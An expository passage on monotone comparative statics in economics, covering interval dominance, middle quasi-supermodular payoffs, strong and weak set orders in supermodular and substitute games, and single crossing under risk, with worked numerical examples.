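Every term is at least 0, so the gain is at least αₘ₊₁ times the gain at δ, which is enough for interval dominance. In the example, the owner is indifferent between stopping after period 1 and after period 3 at δ = 0.8, because the loss and the last payment are each worth 2.56. At δ = 0.9 the loss grows to 3.24 and the payment to 3.645, so the owner continues through period 3. The same inequality, applied from date 0, shows that the project is worth at least as much to the more patient owner.

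Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, credit Kenneth Arrow and David Levhari with the first proof, in 1969, which was complicated and needed extra assumptions. They also explain why calculus does not help. When cash flows continuously, the project's value has a local peak at each date when the flow turns from positive to negative. These dates do not depend on the discount rate, so the derivative formula would predict no response. Patience affects the best date only by changing which peak is highest, and when that happens the best date jumps.

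The result requires that the owner can stop at any date and pays nothing to do so. Amartya Sen showed in 1975 that a more patient owner may stop earlier if stopping is costly. Suppose a mine owner must pay 10 to clean up on closing, and can delay this for one period by accepting a loss of 2 now. Waiting costs 2 + 10δ, which is 9 at δ = 0.7 and 11 at δ = 0.9, so only the more patient owner closes now. Quah and Strulovici prove that, when cash flows are uncertain, the more patient owner stops later if the payoff on stopping is never negative. Their result covers a worker searching for a job and a firm testing a new technology, even if they learn as they go. It can fail when the owner also influences the cash flows.

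### A test with derivatives

The argument about stopping also gives a simple test for choices on a continuous interval. If f and g are differentiable (or at least equal to the integrals of their derivatives) and there is a positive, increasing function α with

g′(x) ≥ α(x)f′(x)

at every x, then g interval-dominates f. To see why, let x″ be best under f from x′ to x″, and write F(x) = f(x″) − f(x), which is at least 0 on this range. Integrating by parts,

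g(x″) − g(x′) ≥ ∫ α(x)f′(x) dx = α(x′)F(x′) + ∫ F(x) dα(x) ≥ α(x′)(f(x″) − f(x′)).

Since α(x′) is positive, g(x″) − g(x′) is at least 0, and it is positive if f(x″) > f(x′). When α is constant, the inequality holds for every pair of choices, and g also dominates f in the single-crossing order. For a continuous cash flow, lowering the discount rate from r to r̄ multiplies the slope of the project's value at date x by e^((r − r̄)x), a factor that is positive and increasing in x.

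Quah and Strulovici also apply the test to a firm that faces higher demand and higher costs at once. Let P(x) be the price at which x units sell and C(x) the cost, and suppose a boom changes them to P̃ and C̃. Write R(x) = xP(x) for the old revenue and a(x) = P̃(x)/P(x), so that the new revenue is a(x)R(x). If a is increasing and is never less than C̃′(x)/C′(x), then the slope of the new profit is

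aR′ + a′R − C̃′ ≥ aR′ − aC′,

which is a(x) times the slope of the old profit. Output therefore does not fall. For example, the boom could raise marginal cost by 10% and the price by 10% plus a further 1% for each unit sold. Neither the demand curve nor profit has to have any particular shape.

Interval dominance may not survive an extra term in the payoff, so Quah and Strulovici define a stronger version. It requires the gain from x′ to x″ to be at least as large under g as under f, but only for pairs where x″ is at least as good under f as every choice from x′ to x″. The derivative test establishes this when α is never below 1, as in the stopping problem. The property survives if we subtract the same increasing cost from both payoffs. Because the cost is highest at x″, any x″ that is at least as good as the choices below it after the cost is subtracted was also at least as good before.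 So the more patient owner still stops later if running the project also requires effort that both owners value equally. If the extra term can have any shape, the payoffs must have increasing differences for all pairs.

Interval dominance is defined the same way with several choice variables, where "between" means at least as high as one choice and no higher than the other in every component. *Comparative Statics with the Interval Dominance Order* (Quah and Strulovici, 2007) shows that, under this condition, all the variables cannot fall together except through a tie. To conclude that all variables rise, the paper also requires one of the two payoffs to satisfy a similarly weakened form of quasi-supermodularity, whose two implications need to hold only when a is best among the choices between a ∧ b and a. The conclusion then holds on sublattices that are also intervals, while Milgrom and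 Shannon's stronger assumptions guarantee it on every sublattice. The derivative test still applies if the same increasing function α works for all the partial derivatives.

### One quasi-supermodular payoff in between

Interval dominance relaxes the condition on how the payoff changes, while Amir and Rietzke relax the condition on its shape. Their approach applies when an economist wants to compare only two problems, such as those under a tax and a subsidy or those of a firm and a social planner. The economist then needs to find only one quasi-supermodular payoff that lies between the payoffs of the two problems.

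Let the two problems have payoffs f₀ and f₁ and choice sets S₀ and S₁, and suppose that some payoff f꜀, with a choice set S꜀ on which it has a best choice, satisfies three conditions:

- f꜀ is quasi-supermodular;
- f꜀ single-crossing dominates f₀, and f₁ single-crossing dominates f꜀;
- S꜀ is above S₀, and S₁ is above S꜀, in the strong set order.

Then the best choices in the second problem are above those in the first, and the best choices in the middle problem lie between them. The original payoffs don't have to be quasi-supermodular. When the choice set is the same in all three problems and is a sublattice, the last condition holds automatically.

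The proof adds one step to Milgrom and Shannon's. Take b best in S₀ under f₀ and a best in S₁ under f₁. Transitivity of the strong set order puts a ∧ b in S₀ and a ∨ b in S₁. Then

f₀(b) ≥ f₀(a ∧ b), because b is best in S₀;

so f꜀(b) ≥ f꜀(a ∧ b), by single-crossing dominance;

so f꜀(a ∨ b) ≥ f꜀(a), by quasi-supermodularity;

so f₁(a ∨ b) ≥ f₁(a), by single-crossing dominance.

Hence a ∨ b is best in S₁. If a ∧ b were not best in S₀, all four inequalities would be strict, and a would not be best in S₁. The same argument, applied to the middle problem and each of the other two, shows that the middle problem's best choices lie between theirs.

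For differentiable payoffs on a product of intervals, a simple test is whether some supermodular f꜀ has partial derivatives that are, at every point, at least the corresponding ones of f₀ and at most those of f₁. The gain from moving to a higher choice is the integral of a payoff's partial derivatives along an upward path, so it can only grow or stay the same from f₀ to f꜀ and from f꜀ to f₁.

Amir and Rietzke first use this to ask when a monopolist that sells several goods produces less of each than a planner who maximises total surplus. The planner's marginal gain from each good is its price minus its marginal cost. The monopolist's marginal gain also includes the change in revenue from everything it already sells, since an extra unit can change those prices. If that change in revenue is never positive and total surplus is supermodular, the monopolist produces less of every good.

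For example, suppose that outputs q₁ and q₂ sell at prices 10 − q₁ − q₂/2 and 10 − q₂ − q₁/2. Buyers see the goods as substitutes, but making them together saves money, so the total cost is 6q₁ + 6q₂ − ¾q₁q₂ for outputs up to 8. The marginal gain from good 1 is 4 − q₁ + q₂/4 for the planner and 4 − 2q₁ − q₂/4 for the monopolist. It rises with q₂ for the planner and falls for the monopolist, so surplus is supermodular but profit is not. The planner makes 16/3 of each good and the monopolist makes 16/9. Here the planner's payoff itself serves as the middle payoff. Milgrom and Shannon's proof would also work, since it uses quasi-supermodularity for only one of the two payoffs.

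The conditions are harder to satisfy when buyers see the goods as complements. If a monopolist sells a lot of good 2 and none of good 1, the first unit of good 1 brings in its own price and also raises the price of good 2, while the planner counts only the price of good 1. The monopolist therefore gains more from that unit than the planner does, unless the price of good 1 falls extremely steeply at small quantities. To apply the test to complements, we may need to know that neither the monopolist nor the planner would choose very small quantities.

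Two problems can also be compared through a middle payoff that belongs to neither. Suppose that a new technology lowers a monopolist's marginal costs, and that each good has a constant that lies between its old and new marginal costs at all output levels. If revenue is supermodular, so is the profit calculated with these constants as unit costs, and its derivatives lie between those of the old and new profits. The new technology therefore raises the output of every good, even if the goods compete for capacity under both technologies.

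### A tax against a subsidy

A government can also tax a polluting firm's output or subsidise its research. Suppose the firm makes one, two or three batches, with or without a research project. The tax is 2.5 per batch, and the subsidy for doing research is 1.5. Each pair in the table lists the firm's profit without research, then its profit with research.

| Batches | Tax | No policy | Subsidy |
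|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5, 6.5 | 10, 9 | 10, 10.5 |
| 2 | 8, 6 | 13, 11 | 13, 12.5 |
| 3 | 7.5, 6.5 | 15, 14 | 15, 15.5 |

Profit without any policy is quasi-supermodular, because more batches always raise it and research always lowers it. Profit under the tax is not, because a second batch raises it without research but not with research. Profit under the subsidy is not either, because research raises it with one batch but not with two. Removing the tax never makes a higher choice less attractive relative to a lower one, and neither does then adding the subsidy. The no-policy profit is therefore a valid middle payoff. The firm makes two batches without research under the tax, three without research under no policy, and three with research under the subsidy.

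The argument works for any tax that increases with output and any subsidy that increases with research, as long as profit before policy is quasi-supermodular. If research also reduces emissions, a tax on emissions rewards research too, and the comparison could go the other way. In that case, Amir and Rietzke require that an extra unit of research always earns at least as much in subsidy as it would save in tax. They also assume that profit is supermodular, so that profit plus the subsidy is supermodular too and can serve as the middle payoff.

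The theorem does not rank two policies on the same side of the middle one. For example, when the landlord stopped paying, the shop owner went from having both the guard and the alarm to having only the guard, and then, when guards became more expensive, to having only the alarm. Each of these later choices is below having both, but neither is below the other. If single crossing holds along a parameter and the payoff is quasi-supermodular at only one value, the best choices at parameter values below it are lower than those at values above it, although they may not be monotone on either side.

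### Are joint conditions worth the trouble?

Amir and Rietzke also find the exact condition for best choices to rise whenever the payoff changes from f₀ to f₁ and the choice set rises or stays the same. For any a and b, if a is at least as good as a ∧ b under f₀, then a ∨ b must be at least as good as b under f₁, and the same must hold with "strictly better" in place of "at least as good". The condition holds if some quasi-supermodular payoff lies between f₀ and f₁ in the single-crossing order. With one choice variable, it is the same as single-crossing dominance.

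Curello and Sinander prefer separate conditions for the change in the payoff and for the payoff's shape. They call conditions that restrict both at once "omnibus" and consider them formally weaker but harder to interpret or to verify in applications. This description fits the exact condition, which compares one move under f₀ with a different move under f₁. With two variables, it splits into two familiar conditions, single-crossing dominance and the requirement that if increasing one variable raises the payoff under f₀ when the other is low, it also does so under f₁ when the other is high. With three or more variables, it imposes further restrictions.

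The objection has less force against the theorem about a middle payoff, which uses only single crossing and quasi-supermodularity. That theorem is hard to apply because one has to find the middle payoff. Profit without any policy, total surplus and profit at constant unit costs are natural candidates in the examples, but other problems may have no such candidate, and failing to find a middle payoff doesn't show that the best choices move the wrong way. There is no dispute about the meaning of necessity. Curello and Sinander cite Amir and Rietzke's point that the classic necessity results are weaker and subtler than they may seem, and Curello and Sinander's own theorem on persuasion predicts a definite direction of change for payoffs that are not quasi-supermodular.

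## Strong or weak set order: the dispute and the evidence from games

Curello and Sinander state their prediction in the weak set order, while Topkis, Milgrom and Shannon use the strong one. B is above A in the weak set order if every element of A has something in B at least as high, and every element of B has something in A at least as low. For sets of numbers with a largest and a smallest element, this means neither the largest nor the smallest element falls from A to B. So {2, 4} is above {1, 3} in the weak order, but not in the strong one.

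The weak order is transitive, and every set is above itself, including sets like {(1, 0), (0, 1)} that are not sublattices. But two different sets can each be above the other, so a change can count as both a rise and a fall. This happens with {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, which have the same largest and smallest elements. Under the strong order, two non-empty sets can each be above the other only if they are equal.

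### What the weak order leaves out

Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics*, work out exactly what separates the two orders. If A and B are non-empty sublattices, B is above A in the strong order exactly when three things hold:

- B is above A in the weak order;
- the union of A and B is a sublattice;
- any element of one set that lies between two elements of the other set belongs to that other set too (the "sandwich property").

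These conditions are sufficient. Let a be in A and b in B. Their join a ∨ b is in the union. If it were in A but not in B, then by the weak order some c in B would be at least as high as a ∨ b. Then a ∨ b would lie between b and c, so by the sandwich property it would be in B, a contradiction. The same argument with the order reversed shows that the meet is in A. Conversely, the strong order implies the weak one, and it puts the join and meet of any a in A and b in B into the union. If x is in A and y ≤ x ≤ z for some y and z in B, then x is the join of x and y, so the strong order puts x in B.

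The sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} fail only the sandwich property, because 2 lies between 1 and 3 but is not in the first set, and 3 lies between 2 and 4 but is not in the second. The firm that wants either of two machines always has {(1, 0), (0, 1)} as its set of best choices, which fails only the condition on the union.

Che and colleagues argue that the weak order loses nothing of substance, because the two extra conditions treat A and B alike and so carry no information about which set is higher. That is true of the direction of change, but the sandwich property still matters for what we can conclude about one person. Suppose a buyer can choose among four sizes:

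| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff at t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff at t′ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best sizes are {1, 3} at t and {2, 4} at t′. The buyer may move from 3 down to 2, and a bonus of 0.5 for staying at 3 would not prevent it. When best choices rise in the strong order, a buyer who moves down is indifferent between the two sizes at both parameter values, so any bonus for staying would prevent the move. Removing options can also reverse a rise in the weak order. If the shop stocks only sizes 2 and 3, the best size falls from 3 to 2.

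The strong order is also more closely linked to selections, which are rules that pick one best choice for each parameter value. When every set of best choices has a largest element, picking that element gives an increasing selection. A finite sublattice always has a largest element, but the set {(1, 0), (0, 1)} has none. For choices on the number line, *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) cites a proof by Kukushkin that any correspondence rising in the strong order has an increasing selection. If these sets are finite, the weak order is enough, since the largest element rises.

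In *Weak and strong monotone comparative statics* (1995), Shannon gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two other senses of "rising". One is weak but still guarantees an increasing selection, and the other is strong enough to rule out a decreasing one. Che and colleagues describe the weaker notion as requiring the join to be in the upper set or the meet to be in the lower set, but not necessarily both. The move from {1, 3} to {2, 3} passes this test but fails the strong order, because 2 was not a best choice before. The move from {1, 3} to {2, 4} fails both.

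Curello and Sinander consider the weak order more natural. They think the strong order is widespread because it gives clean necessity results, not because its extra strength has an interpretation. But those results depend less on the strong order than this suggests. Milgrom and Shannon's proof that single crossing is necessary uses menus with two comparable options, where the two orders agree because the largest and smallest best choices determine the whole set. So best choices rise in the weak order on every menu only if single crossing holds, and with one choice variable, single crossing also makes them rise in the strong order.

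The proof for quasi-supermodularity also works in the weak order. It compares the menus {a ∧ b, a} and {b, a ∨ b}, and if a and b are not comparable, a ∨ b is the only option on the second menu that is at least as high as a. The choice between the orders therefore matters mainly when the menu is fixed, or when a set describes something other than one person's best choices.

### Sets that describe more than one person

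Suppose Ann's only best choice rises from 1 to 2 and Bob's rises from 3 to 4. Each rises in the strong order, but the set of choices that either might make goes from {1, 3} to {2, 4}, which is a rise in the weak order and not in the strong order. Che and colleagues prove that taking unions preserves the weak order and taking intersections preserves the strong order. The strong order therefore suits the set of choices that everyone in a group considers best, and the weak order suits the set of choices that at least one person considers best.

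An analyst who knows only that a customer is either like Ann or like Bob also has to work with the union of Ann's and Bob's sets of best choices. *Single-crossing dominance* shows that if the set of preferences the customer might have rises in a weakened version of the strong order, so does the set of choices that might be best.

Two further cases favour the weak order. Curello and Sinander point out that sets of optimal information policies need not be sublattices, so the strong order is awkward for comparing them. For substitutes, Galichon and colleagues order sets of quantities using exchanges in place of joins and meets. The resulting order differs from the strong order, but both imply the weak one.

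### Games with strategic complements

In a game, each player's payoff depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best response to the others. A game is supermodular, or has strategic complements, if each player's payoff is supermodular in the player's own action and has increasing differences in that action and the others' actions. The others' actions act as a parameter in each player's choice. Topkis's theorem therefore implies that a player's set of best responses rises in the strong order when the others raise their actions.

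Two shops on one street each choose to stay open for 1, 2, 3 or 4 hours in the evening. On ordinary days, a shop's ideal is 1 hour if the other stays open for 1 or 2 hours, and 3 hours if the other stays open for 3 or 4. In December, these ideals rise to 2 and 4. A shop's payoff is minus the squared distance between its hours and its ideal. This payoff has increasing differences because the ideal rises with the other shop's hours and with the season. The equilibria are (1, 1) and (3, 3) on ordinary days, and (2, 2) and (4, 4) in December.

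The smallest and the largest equilibrium both rise, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski explains why. A lattice is complete if every subset has a join and a meet, as in any finite lattice. By the theorem, an increasing function from a complete lattice to itself has a largest and a smallest fixed point. In a finite game, we can find the smallest equilibrium step by step. Everyone starts at the lowest action, and each player then repeatedly moves to the smallest best response. Actions only rise, so the process stops at an equilibrium. It can't go past any other equilibrium e, because while the actions are at or below e, the smallest best responses to them are at or below the smallest best responses to e, which are at or below e itself.

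Let e be the smallest equilibrium at a higher parameter value. The smallest best responses at the lower value are no higher than those at the higher value, so the process at the lower value can't go past e either. The smallest equilibrium therefore rises with the parameter. Running the same process downwards from the highest actions shows that the largest equilibrium rises too. Every old equilibrium is then at or below the largest new one, and every new equilibrium is at or above the smallest old one, so the equilibrium set rises in the weak order.

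The strong order fails in the example because the join of (3, 3) and (2, 2) is (3, 3), which is not an equilibrium in December. Each shop always has exactly one best response, so ties do not cause the failure. Che and colleagues see no obvious way to restore the strong order by assuming stronger complementarities, short of assuming a unique equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium players reach

The strong order can fail even when a set of equilibria is compared with itself. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) gives an example in which six people choose between two actions, such as using a messaging app or not. Each wants to use it if more than 60% of their contacts do. The pairs in contact are 1–6, 2–3, 2–4, 2–6 and 4–5. In the four equilibria, the users are nobody, {2, 3, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 6} and everybody. The strong order would also require {2, 3}, the people common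 to the two middle sets, to be an equilibrium, but person 2 would then stop using the app because only one of their three contacts uses it.

The meet of the two middle equilibria, {2, 3}, is not an equilibrium, because only one of person 2's three contacts would be using the app. Person 2 would leave, and then person 3 would leave too. So the equilibrium set is not a sublattice, and it is not above itself in the strong order. It is still a lattice in its own right, in which "nobody" is the highest equilibrium below both of the middle ones. Neary proves that we can always find this highest equilibrium by taking the lower of each player's two actions, then letting players who want to lower their actions do so until nobody does.

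Suppose the app improves, so that people want to use it if more than 45% of their contacts do. The four equilibria are now nobody, {4, 5}, {1, 6} and everybody. The middle equilibria are smaller even though the app is better, because a pair of contacts can now keep each other on the app without person 2. But the largest and smallest equilibria are the same as before, so in the weak order the old and new sets of equilibria are each above the other.

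Studying how players adjust gives a more definite answer. Neary considers players who revise their actions one at a time, in any order, each moving to a best response. They reach the lowest equilibrium they can if they first lower their actions until nobody wants to go lower, then raise them until nobody wants to go higher. Reversing the two phases leads to the highest equilibrium they can reach. Neary proves this for games with two actions and unique best responses, and notes that it extends to larger ordered sets of actions.

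If the parameter rises when players are at an equilibrium, nobody wants to lower their action. The downward phase then changes nothing in either procedure, so both lead to the same equilibrium, which is at or above the old one. The players reach only this equilibrium, whatever the order in which they revise. If {2, 3, 4, 5} were using the app before it improved, person 6 now joins because half of their contacts use it, then 1 joins, and everybody ends up on the app. In December, shops that were at (3, 3) go to (4, 4) and never to (2, 2). A rise in the parameter can lead to a lower equilibrium only if players coordinate afresh instead of adjusting from where they were.

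From other starting points, players may be able to reach several equilibria, but not necessarily all those between the lowest and the highest. If the threshold is 60% and 2, 4, 5 and 6 start on the app, the six people can end up with nobody, everybody or {2, 3, 4, 5} using it, but never {1, 2, 3, 6}. To reach {1, 2, 3, 6}, 4 and 5 would have to leave, which can happen only after 2 leaves, and 2 leaves only when neither 3 nor 6 is using the app. After that, neither 3 nor 6 will join before 2 returns, and 2 will not return until at least one of them joins.

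### Games with strategic substitutes

In Cournot's model, firms choose outputs and the price falls with total output. When rivals produce more, the price is lower and a firm gains less by expanding. Payoffs therefore have decreasing differences in a firm's own output and its rivals' outputs, and best responses fall as rivals produce more. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes.

With two firms, we can reverse the order on one firm's output, as we did with the shop owner's alarm. The game then has strategic complements, so it has an equilibrium. But in the reversed order, a subsidy to both firms pushes one choice up and the other down, as a higher output price did for the firm with capital and labour, so the theorem about rising equilibria no longer applies.

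*Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2010) shows that the problem is real. For example, suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 3 and the price is 12 minus their total output, so each produces 3. If firm 1 receives a subsidy of 1.8 per unit and firm 2 receives 1.2, their outputs rise to 3.8 and 3.2. If the subsidies are instead 2.4 and 0.6, the outputs are 4.4 and 2.6, so firm 2 produces less despite its subsidy. In this model, both outputs rise only if each firm receives at least a third of the combined per-unit subsidy.

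The subsidy encourages firm 2 directly, but it also leads firm 1 to expand, which discourages firm 2. Roy and Sabarwal's condition compares the two effects in two steps. With the 1.8 and 1.2 split, the best responses to the old outputs of 3 are 3.9 and 3.6, and the best responses to these new outputs are 3.6 and 3.15. Both are at least 3, which guarantees an equilibrium at or above the old one. With the other split, the second step gives 4.05 and 2.7, so the condition fails for firm 2. When the condition holds, the best responses to any outputs between the old ones and the first-step ones stay within that range. If the best responses are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then gives an equilibrium there.

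Tarski's approach can't be used in the original order, because two different equilibria are never comparable if best responses are unique. If an equilibrium y were above another equilibrium x, best responses to y would be at or below best responses to x, so y would be at or below x, a contradiction. A similar argument shows that when a parameter makes higher actions more attractive to everyone, the new equilibrium cannot be strictly below the old one. As with decreasing differences in a single person's choice, this rules out a fall but does not guarantee a rise.

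When three firms all compete with one another, reversing orders doesn't produce complements, for the same reason as with three mutual substitutes in one person's choice. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, gives the general rule for games. He treats the players as points in a network and links any two whose actions affect each other's incentives. Order reversal works only if the players split into two groups with every link running between the groups, as with buyers and sellers.

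The guarantee that an equilibrium exists also relies on order reversal. Neary proves that on every network that can't be split into two groups with links only between them, some game with substitutes and two actions has no equilibrium in pure strategies, where nobody randomises. For example, three cafés around a square decide whether to open on Sunday. Opening earns 1.5, minus 2 if the next café clockwise opens and minus 1 if the other one does. Each café wants to do the opposite of its clockwise neighbour, which is impossible for all three at once. Three Cournot firms facing linear demand do have an equilibrium, but proving this requires something other than order reversal, such as continuity.

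### Lotteries, mistakes and pseudo lattices

A player who randomises chooses a lottery over actions, called a mixed strategy. In the usual order, first-order stochastic dominance, one lottery is above another if moving probability from lower actions to higher ones turns the lower lottery into the higher one. Lotteries over a single number form a lattice, but lotteries over two yes-or-no choices do not. Let p be an even chance of (0, 0) or (1, 1), and let q be an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Let r be an even chance of (0, 0) or (1, 0), and let s be an even chance of (0, 0) or (0, 1). Both r and s are below p and q, but no lottery below both p and q is at least as high as both r and s, so p and q have no greatest lower bound, or meet.

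*Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, by Che, Kim and Kojima, replaces lattices with pseudo lattices. In a pseudo lattice, any two elements have at least one minimal upper bound (an upper bound with no other upper bound below it) and at least one maximal lower bound. Any finite set with a largest and a smallest element qualifies. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem still holds, including necessity, when minimal upper bounds and maximal lower bounds replace joins and meets. So the strong order need not be abandoned just because the choice set isn't a lattice.

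Averaging over lotteries can destroy quasi-supermodularity. Suppose the payoff is 2 at (0, 0) and (1, 0), 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 1). This payoff is supermodular, since 1 + 2 is more than 2 + 0. Let p be an even chance of (0, 0) or (1, 1), and let q be an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Let r be an even chance of (0, 0) or (0, 1), which is a maximal lower bound of p and q, and let s be an even chance of (0, 1) or (1, 1), which is a minimal upper bound. Moving up from r to p raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.5. Quasi-supermodularity would then require the move up from q to s to raise it too, but the average falls from 1 to 0.5.

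The weak order still holds with lotteries because expected payoff is linear in the probabilities, so a lottery is best exactly when it uses only best pure actions. If the payoff is supermodular, the best pure actions include a largest and a smallest one, which are also the largest and smallest best lotteries. Both rise with the parameter, so the set of best lotteries rises in the weak order. In a supermodular game, the largest and smallest equilibria are therefore pure even when players can randomise, and the equilibrium set rises in the weak order. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1990 that pure equilibria bound the mixed ones when payoffs are continuous, and Che, Kim and Kojima remove the continuity assumption.

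*Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* also covers price competition in which the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market, where only half of the weak order holds. Suppose a firm's unit cost is 3 and its rival charges 2. The firm can't make a profit, so any price above 2 is a best response, including 8. If the rival raises its price to 6, the only best response in whole numbers is 5, so the old best response of 8 has no new one at or above it. Every new best response still has an old one at or below it, and that half is enough to show that when costs rise, every new equilibrium has an old equilibrium at or below it.

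The most novel application in the paper is to perfect equilibria, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975 to exclude equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake. Suppose a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent decides whether to fight or accommodate it. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, each gets −1 after a fight and 1 after accommodation. Staying out while the incumbent plans to fight is a Nash equilibrium, because the plan doesn't affect the incumbent's payoff if the firm stays out. It is not perfect, because accommodating is strictly better for the incumbent if there is any chance that the firm enters by mistake.

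This game is supermodular if we rank entry above staying out and accommodation above fighting. The equilibrium that perfection excludes is then the smallest Nash equilibrium, so a result about the smallest Nash equilibrium isn't informative about perfect ones. Che, Kim and Kojima require every player to use each action with at least some small probability. The resulting sets of strategies are pseudo lattices but not lattices. In the largest and smallest equilibria of each restricted game, each player puts as much probability as allowed on a single action, and these equilibria rise with the parameter. Che, Kim and Kojima then let the required probabilities shrink to zero to show that the set of perfect equilibria rises in the weak order. This set may have no largest or smallest element, because different ways of shrinking the probabilities can lead to equilibria that are not comparable. They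 leave open when such an element exists.

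## Choice under risk: which conditions survive averaging

Someone who must choose before learning something important, such as next year's demand, averages payoffs over states of the world, just as a player who randomises averages payoffs over actions. Let f(x, t, s) be the payoff from choice x when the parameter is t and the state is s, and let p(s) be the probability of state s. The decision-maker chooses x to maximise the expected payoff V(x, t), which is the sum of p(s)f(x, t, s) over all states. Even if the best choice would rise with t in every state when the state is known, the choice that maximises V may fall with t.

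Increasing differences survive averaging over states, because if the gain from a higher choice never falls with the parameter t in any state, the average gain never falls either. Decreasing differences and supermodularity survive for the same reason. Single crossing may not survive, because it restricts only the signs of the gains, and the sign of an average also depends on their sizes.

### A bet that a richer person refuses

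Suppose a bet has an even chance of losing 1 or winning 1.5. A person values each of the first three units of wealth at 1, the fourth at 0.9 and each further unit at 1/3. Let x = 1 if the person takes the bet and x = 0 if they refuse it, and let t be their wealth before the bet.

| Gain in utility from taking the bet | Wealth 1 | Wealth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| If the bet loses | −1 | −0.9 |
| If the bet wins | 1.5 | 0.5 |
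| Sum | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The gain in each state is single crossing because its sign is the same at both levels of wealth. The expected gain, which is half the sum of these gains, is not single crossing because it is positive at a wealth of 1 and negative at a wealth of 4. This person therefore takes the bet at a wealth of 1 and refuses it at a wealth of 4.

The bet has the same effect on money at both levels of wealth, so the money payoff has increasing differences. Utility is a strictly increasing rescaling of money, and the rescaling would not change the best choice if the person knew the state. It matters here because the person averages the rescaled payoffs across states. Quah and Strulovici point out that if money payoffs have increasing differences in every state, utility has single crossing differences in every state, but usually not increasing differences unless the utility function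 is linear.

### Signed-ratio monotonicity

Let g(t) and h(t) be the gains from a higher choice in two states, and suppose each is single crossing. Then g and h satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity if, whenever g(t) < 0 < h(t), the ratio −g/h is no higher at any t′ > t than at t, and the same holds with g and h exchanged. Quah and Strulovici prove that αg + βh is single crossing for all weights α, β ≥ 0 if and only if g and h satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity.

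The ratio −g/h is the odds at which the person is indifferent. In the example, the person takes the bet if the odds of winning are at least 1/1.5 = 2/3 (a 40% chance) at a wealth of 1, and at least 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 (about a 64% chance) at a wealth of 4. The ratio rises with wealth, so the condition fails. If the chance of winning is between 40% and 64%, the person takes the bet only when poorer. Otherwise, wealth makes no difference to the choice. So the condition is necessary only if the conclusion has to hold for all probabilities.

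To prove this, suppose g(t) < 0 < h(t) and give h the weight α = −g(t)/h(t), so that g + αh is zero at t. If this sum is single crossing, it is at least zero at t′, which means −g(t′)/h(t′) ≤ α. Conversely, suppose the ratio −g/h is no higher at t′ than at t. If g + αh is at least zero at t for some weight α, then α is at least the ratio at t, and therefore at least the ratio at t′, so g + αh is at least zero at t′ too. If neither g nor h is negative at t, both stay non-negative at t′ because each is single crossing.

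With many states, it is enough to check the condition for every pair. If the total gain is at least zero at t, we can split it into parts that are each at least zero and combine at most two states. For example, gains of 1, −2 and 3 split into 1 − 1, −1 + 1 and 2. Each part stays non-negative as t rises, so the total does too. We have to check every pair because the condition is not transitive. The gains t³ and t² + 1 satisfy it, as do t² + 1 and e^(−t), but t³ and e^(−t) do not. For choices that are themselves lotteries, Kartik and colleagues need a stronger condition, because the difference between two lotteries puts negative weights on some outcomes.

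### The link with risk aversion

The person in the example becomes more cautious when richer. Economists usually expect the opposite. They measure caution by absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, the proportional rate at which marginal utility falls as wealth rises. With logarithmic utility it equals 1/wealth, so it decreases with wealth. A person with this utility requires odds of 1.24 to take the same bet at a wealth of 2, but only 0.85 at a wealth of 5.

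Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, show that this connection is exact. They use Menahem Yaari's 1969 definition, under which one person is less risk-averse than another if the second prefers a sure outcome to a lottery whenever the first does. Suppose t indexes a family of utility functions. A person prefers the sure outcome y to a lottery when the gain from having y instead of the lottery's outcome is positive on average. So risk aversion rises with t exactly when this average gain is single crossing in t for every y and every lottery. By Quah and Strulovici's theorem, this means that the gain from having y instead of any other outcome must be single crossing, and these gains must satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity.

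Curello and colleagues also derive their result from John Pratt's 1964 theorem that one person is more risk-averse than another exactly when the first person's utility is an increasing, concave function of the second's. Neither proof requires the outcomes to be amounts of money.

Quah and Strulovici use decreasing absolute risk aversion to study a monopolist who chooses output before knowing demand. A fall in marginal cost would never lower output if the monopolist knew demand, but it can under uncertainty. Suppose a small output earns a profit of 1 for certain, while a large one earns 0 or 2.5 with equal chances, and the monopolist has the same utility as the person offered the bet. The monopolist chooses the large output, which gives an expected utility of 1.25. Now suppose costs fall by 3 for the small output and by 3.1 for the large one. The small output then gives a utility of 3.9 and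 the large one an expected utility of about 3.76, so the monopolist cuts output even though the extra cost of the large output has fallen.

They prove that when costs fall at every output, the firm doesn't reduce output if its owner has decreasing absolute risk aversion and the price is higher and proportionally less sensitive to output in states with higher demand. Under these conditions, producing more raises profit in states where profit is high and lowers it in states where it is low. Lower costs raise profit in every state, so the owner gives the losses less weight relative to the gains. Agnar Sandmo had found in 1971 that a competitive firm whose owner has decreasing absolute risk aversion produces more when the average price rises. The newer result covers firms that influence the price, and the owner need not be risk-averse.

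### When the parameter changes the probabilities

So far the parameter has changed payoffs but not beliefs. Often beliefs change instead, for example when a firm receives good news about demand. Let f(x, s) be the payoff from x in state s, and suppose it has the single crossing property, so that a higher choice is better in high states and worse in low ones.

Suppose a firm that launches a product would lose 1 if demand is weak, because it would notice early and withdraw, lose 4 if demand is middling, and gain 4 if demand is strong. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the expected gain is 0.7, so the firm launches. If it then learns that most of the cases it thought were weak are middling, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the expected gain falls to −0.5. The firm no longer launches, even though the new distribution of demand first-order stochastically dominates the old one.

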